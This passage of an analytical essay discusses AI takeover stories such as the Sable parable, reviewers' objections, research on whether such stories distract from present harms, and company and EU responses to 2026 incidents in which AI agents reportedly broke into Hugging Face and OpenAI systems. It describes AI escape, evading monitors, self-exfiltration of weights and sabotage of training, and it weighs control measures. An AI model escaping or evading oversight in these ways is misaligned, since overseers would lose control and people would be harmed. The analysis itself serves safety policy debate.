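Kraus found the story engaging but thought it showed how people could make Sable's task harder. The company could have stopped when Sable began to think in a language its monitoring tools couldn't interpret. It could have protected the file containing the model, and biological laboratories could have improved their security. Cheap AI models could have read everything Sable wrote. He also thought it implausible that intelligence agencies would blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, or that nobody would suspect an AI of starting the plague.

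The break-ins of 2026 partly support him. Investigators identified AI agents as the culprits, and companies tightened their security afterwards. But Anthropic discovered most of its models' break-ins only when it searched its old records, so a company can be slow to suspect its models even when the evidence is on its own computers.

Other critics disliked how Yudkowsky and Soares wrote. Transformer's *Book Review*, though from an outlet that shares much of their concern, complained that their "fantasy-novel flourishes" don't project competence, which it considered a particular problem for a book that demands such drastic policies. Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", poor technical analysis and worse geopolitics. He noticed that the sceptics in its parables tend to scoff at a wiser character shortly before dying horribly. He also objected that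 the book leaves out how anyone would get from today's AI to one like Sable and why every safeguard would fail.

Taste explains some of this. The reviewer who found the story solid also loved the writing and found the audiobook's narrator hilarious. But a reader who takes the prose as a sign that the book isn't serious may never evaluate the argument, regardless of what the AI in the story starts with.

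The reviewers mostly doubted things that don't depend on how much Sable owns. One exception is Collier's mockery of the molecular machines "with the strength of diamond," which appear late in the story and come from the older minimal-asset tradition.

| Objection | Would giving the AI more at the start answer it? |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology may be impossible | Partly, if the AI has robots and factories to use instead |
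| The AI becomes capable too suddenly | Partly, because a less capable AI might then be able to win |
| The AI's rivals would stop it | Only if its advantage over them also grows |
| The company takes too few precautions | No, and more resources may bring more supervision |
| The AI would have no reason to rebel | No |
| The storytelling is poor | No |

### Reviewers who doubted the story but not the danger

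People can reject a takeover story without dismissing the risk, as most of these reviewers did. Kraus concluded that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Collier said she would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies, and The Argument's reviewer isn't "sleeping easy". Ball was unusual among these reviewers in coming away unconvinced.

This is weak evidence that backfiring is rare, because most of the reviewers had been thinking about AI risk for years and had other reasons to worry. leplen and Nielsen were concerned about people who hear a takeover story first and have no other reason to worry. If the story puts them off, such people stop reading and seldom write long reviews.

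*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is the closest account to a newcomer's. The reviewer has a background in social science and national security. Before reading the book, the reviewer considered extinction by AI far-fetched and suspected that AI executives talked about it to make their products sound impressive. Afterwards the reviewer was "really just not sure", a substantial change given that they found the parables distracting and several arguments incomplete.

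One reader found Yudkowsky and Soares most persuasive when they argued that nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it becomes dangerous, so a company could build a dangerous one by accident. The story of Sable, their fictional AI, didn't change the reader's mind. They also seemed sincere to this reader because they want a ban that would cost AI companies money. Trust in a writer can therefore rise as well as fall, for reasons that have little to do with the plot.

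The story raised new doubts. The reader wondered why Sable cares about survival at all, and why it identifies with the numbers that make up the model instead of with one running copy. The reader also asked why there would be no period when an AI might win but people might still stop it. Human attackers often strike too early, and an AI that expected its developers to retrain it might have to do the same. A failed attempt could then serve as a warning if people acted on it.

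### The case for telling it anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their choice of story on a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the danger feels much more real to some people once they vividly imagine one path to ruin. A reader may agree that a superintelligence could defeat humanity and still have no idea what that would involve, or what anyone could do about it. A concrete story can help. For example, Kraus could explain in his list of precautions where he would have stopped Sable, because the story described particular moments when he could intervene.

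They also admit that making a story more believable can make it less accurate. They point out that a writer describing modern life to readers in 1925 would have to explain social media and globalisation to people who had mostly never driven a car or seen a refrigerator, and a true account would sound absurd. They expect the real future to seem just as strange, and call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". On this view, a reader's sense that a story is far-fetched is poor evidence against it. But the same reasoning could be used to defend almost any story, so it can't count in favour of a particular one.

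Yudkowsky and Soares handicapped Sable by making its developer, Galvanic, fairly careful, so that readers wouldn't put the AI's victory down to recklessness. Yudkowsky's older stories go further by giving the AI no helpful developer at all. The handicap works only if readers notice it. Kraus still thought Galvanic careless, and the reviewer who called the story solid could think of precautions the company had missed. That reviewer didn't mind, since it is easy to read the story as one about a real company that isn't especially responsible. A careless Galvanic may even be more believable to readers who have seen how companies behave.

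Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on the book's arguments, not its plot, and they invite anyone who finds Sable unconvincing to write an equally detailed story. In their experience, the optimistic versions make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is useful because a sceptic has to decide what the AI can do, what people have given it and who is watching. It isn't a neutral test, though, because Yudkowsky and Soares decide what counts as unrealistic, and critics dispute their views on how hard an AI would be to align and how powerful it would be.

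## Whether the story draws attention away from deployed AI

Some critics of takeover stories object mainly to what people neglect while discussing them. One group says that stories about AI takeover distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. A campaigner against biased hiring software, for example, may think all talk of takeover is a waste of time. Another group accepts that takeover is a serious danger, but says that stories in which the AI starts with almost nothing distract people from AIs that already have computers, trusted access and work to do. Someone persuaded by Karnofsky's calculation may worry a great deal about takeover and still find the emailed laboratory order irrelevant.

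### Present harms

In 2023, the journal Nature ran an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, it concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites Alex Hanna and Emily Bender for the stronger claim that talk of what AI might do one day diverts attention from harm researchers have already documented, and that the diversion suits technology companies.

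*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and questions each one. For example, critics claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry. Even if the talk did bring in money, the money wouldn't necessarily reduce work on present harms. The paper finds the complaint about technology executives more plausible, since executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms.

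Hoes and Gilardi tested whether people are distracted in this way. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants were divided into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone.

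Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
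| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would have passed the usual 5% test by luck even if the headlines had no effect. In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

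The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of present problems. Her wording fits the evidence better, because participants rated each danger separately and could rate both highly. Front-page space and parliamentary committee time are limited, so time a committee uses to discuss extinction isn't available for hiring software.

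The experiments therefore can't show what happens to press coverage, funding or legislation. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines, so they couldn't observe whether editors who run stories about extinction drop stories about bias. They also studied members of the public, not people who award grants or draft laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, contrasts these experiments on individuals with work on institutions by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI make documented harms less visible. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

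### AIs that people have already equipped

Hoes and Gilardi didn't compare headlines about AIs with different starting assets, so their results don't bear on whether minimal-asset stories distract from better-equipped AIs. Such stories could distract because the two kinds of AI raise different questions, and the same few people often have to deal with both. Someone who pictures an escape will want to know whether the AI can reach the internet, whether it could talk its way past a gatekeeper, and whether anyone has tested it before release. Someone who pictures an AI with a job will want to know what it may read, spend and change, who watches it when the company's own staff use it, and whether the work could continue if it were switched off.

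Suppose a company's security team has time for one project this year. It estimates a 1% chance of takeover by an escaped AI and a 4% chance of takeover by an AI that misuses its access. Better containment would halve the first risk, removing half a percentage point, and tighter permissions would halve the second, removing two. A team that knew only Yudkowsky's story might choose containment and give up three quarters of the possible risk reduction.

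Nobody seems to have measured whether takeover stories draw real teams' attention away from deployed AI. A researcher could give officials different stories and ask them to divide a budget, or compare companies' safety spending before and after their staff took up a particular story. For now there are only opinions. One person interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said the "wonderful stories" in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. A survey respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than slow damage to society. Neither expert shows that a story has led anyone to neglect the greater danger, though both may be right about where it lies.

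AI companies and their evaluators neglected the models that companies use internally. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, applies risk assessments to released models but only "in some cases" to models used internally.

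Minimal-asset stories are a poor explanation for this gap. The AI in "AGI Ruin" is dangerous as soon as it is capable enough, whether or not the company has any customers. A person who took that story seriously would want to test the model during training rather than wait for its release. It seems more likely that evaluators concentrated on release because companies sell released models and most product laws apply once a product is on sale.

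### What companies and regulators did in 2026

The break-ins of 2026 allow a rough test of whether fear of escape crowds out other concerns. If it does, companies that had just suffered an escape should have improved their containment and done little else.

OpenAI improved its containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced in October that the company's most advanced models would train and take tests in offline environments. This rule covers research, and the company notes that customers use its released models in different settings. The rule makes escape during training harder, but it doesn't limit what a released agent can do with a customer's email account.

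In August, OpenAI also tightened its models' permissions and network access inside its own systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before they continue it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists separate measures for research, internal use and release. It calls for containment during research, and for alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model.

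OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research computers. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. This helps against an AI that misuses OpenAI's hardware, but it can't stop a copy running on someone else's. Someone also has to notice the problem and decide to stop the model, which took eleven days in July.

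Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining the company's control, whether models try to do so during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

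These questions are about equipped AIs, but the evaluators have less freedom than employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will study at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but they can't publish results about such models, which are closer than released models to the AI in a resource-rich story. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and the public will get only the part about released models.

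European regulators have a similar problem with the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that aren't yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers a model that breaks out of a laboratory test into the real world. In September, the European Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty.

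The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its first requests to developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

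The choice of story could affect what regulation covers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. A rule that applied only at that point would cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but not an agent that stayed on its developer's computers and quietly sabotaged the training of the next model. The Commission's suggestion about internal use could cover both cases.

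| Measure | Helps against an AI that escapes | Helps against an AI that misuses what people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Training without live internet access | Yes | Very little, since it keeps the company's computers |
| Tighter permissions | Yes, because it has fewer ways out | Yes |
| Control Room | Only until a copy runs elsewhere | Yes, on OpenAI's research computers |
| Safety documents before training continues | Yes | Yes, if they cover internal use |
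| Evaluators inside the company | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act applied only after a breakout | Yes | No |
| AI Act applied to internal use | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping people able to do the work themselves | No | Yes |

Most of these measures help against both dangers, so there is little sign that fear of escape kept people from addressing other risks. But the companies and regulators were responding to real break-ins, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how people respond to a story alone.

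The last row is different because none of the measures OpenAI or the Commission took would achieve it. Even if OpenAI sealed its training runs perfectly, its customers could keep handing over work that they later forget how to do, which is how people lose control in "Gradual Disempowerment". Minimal-asset stories give no reason to worry about this because nobody in them depends on the AI. But companies earn money when customers depend on their products, so they might well neglect the problem even if nobody had ever told such a story.

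### When the AI was trusted first

People who reject the distraction claim often reply that the two dangers are the same. An escaped AI must have been running somewhere before it escaped, and Yudkowsky's stories leave out how a company builds it, gives it hardware and puts it to work. All of this happens to Sable before it steals its own weights. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July the agents compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Giving agents fewer permissions and watching them more closely would make both kinds of break-in harder. In the example of the security team, tighter permissions might therefore lower the 1% as well as the 4%.

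*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage done by existing AI can make other threats to humanity worse. For instance, a government that has lost public trust because of AI-generated falsehoods would find it harder to respond to an engineered pandemic. If the paper is right, some work on today's harms also reduces the risk of extinction.

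Problems with the same cause may still need different solutions. Companies increasingly use AI to monitor other AI, so to contain one model they may give a second model access to the first one's records and let the second decide which alarms people see. A company that fears a model might escape may also delay its release but keep using it for research. The model then stays off the internet but helps build its successor.
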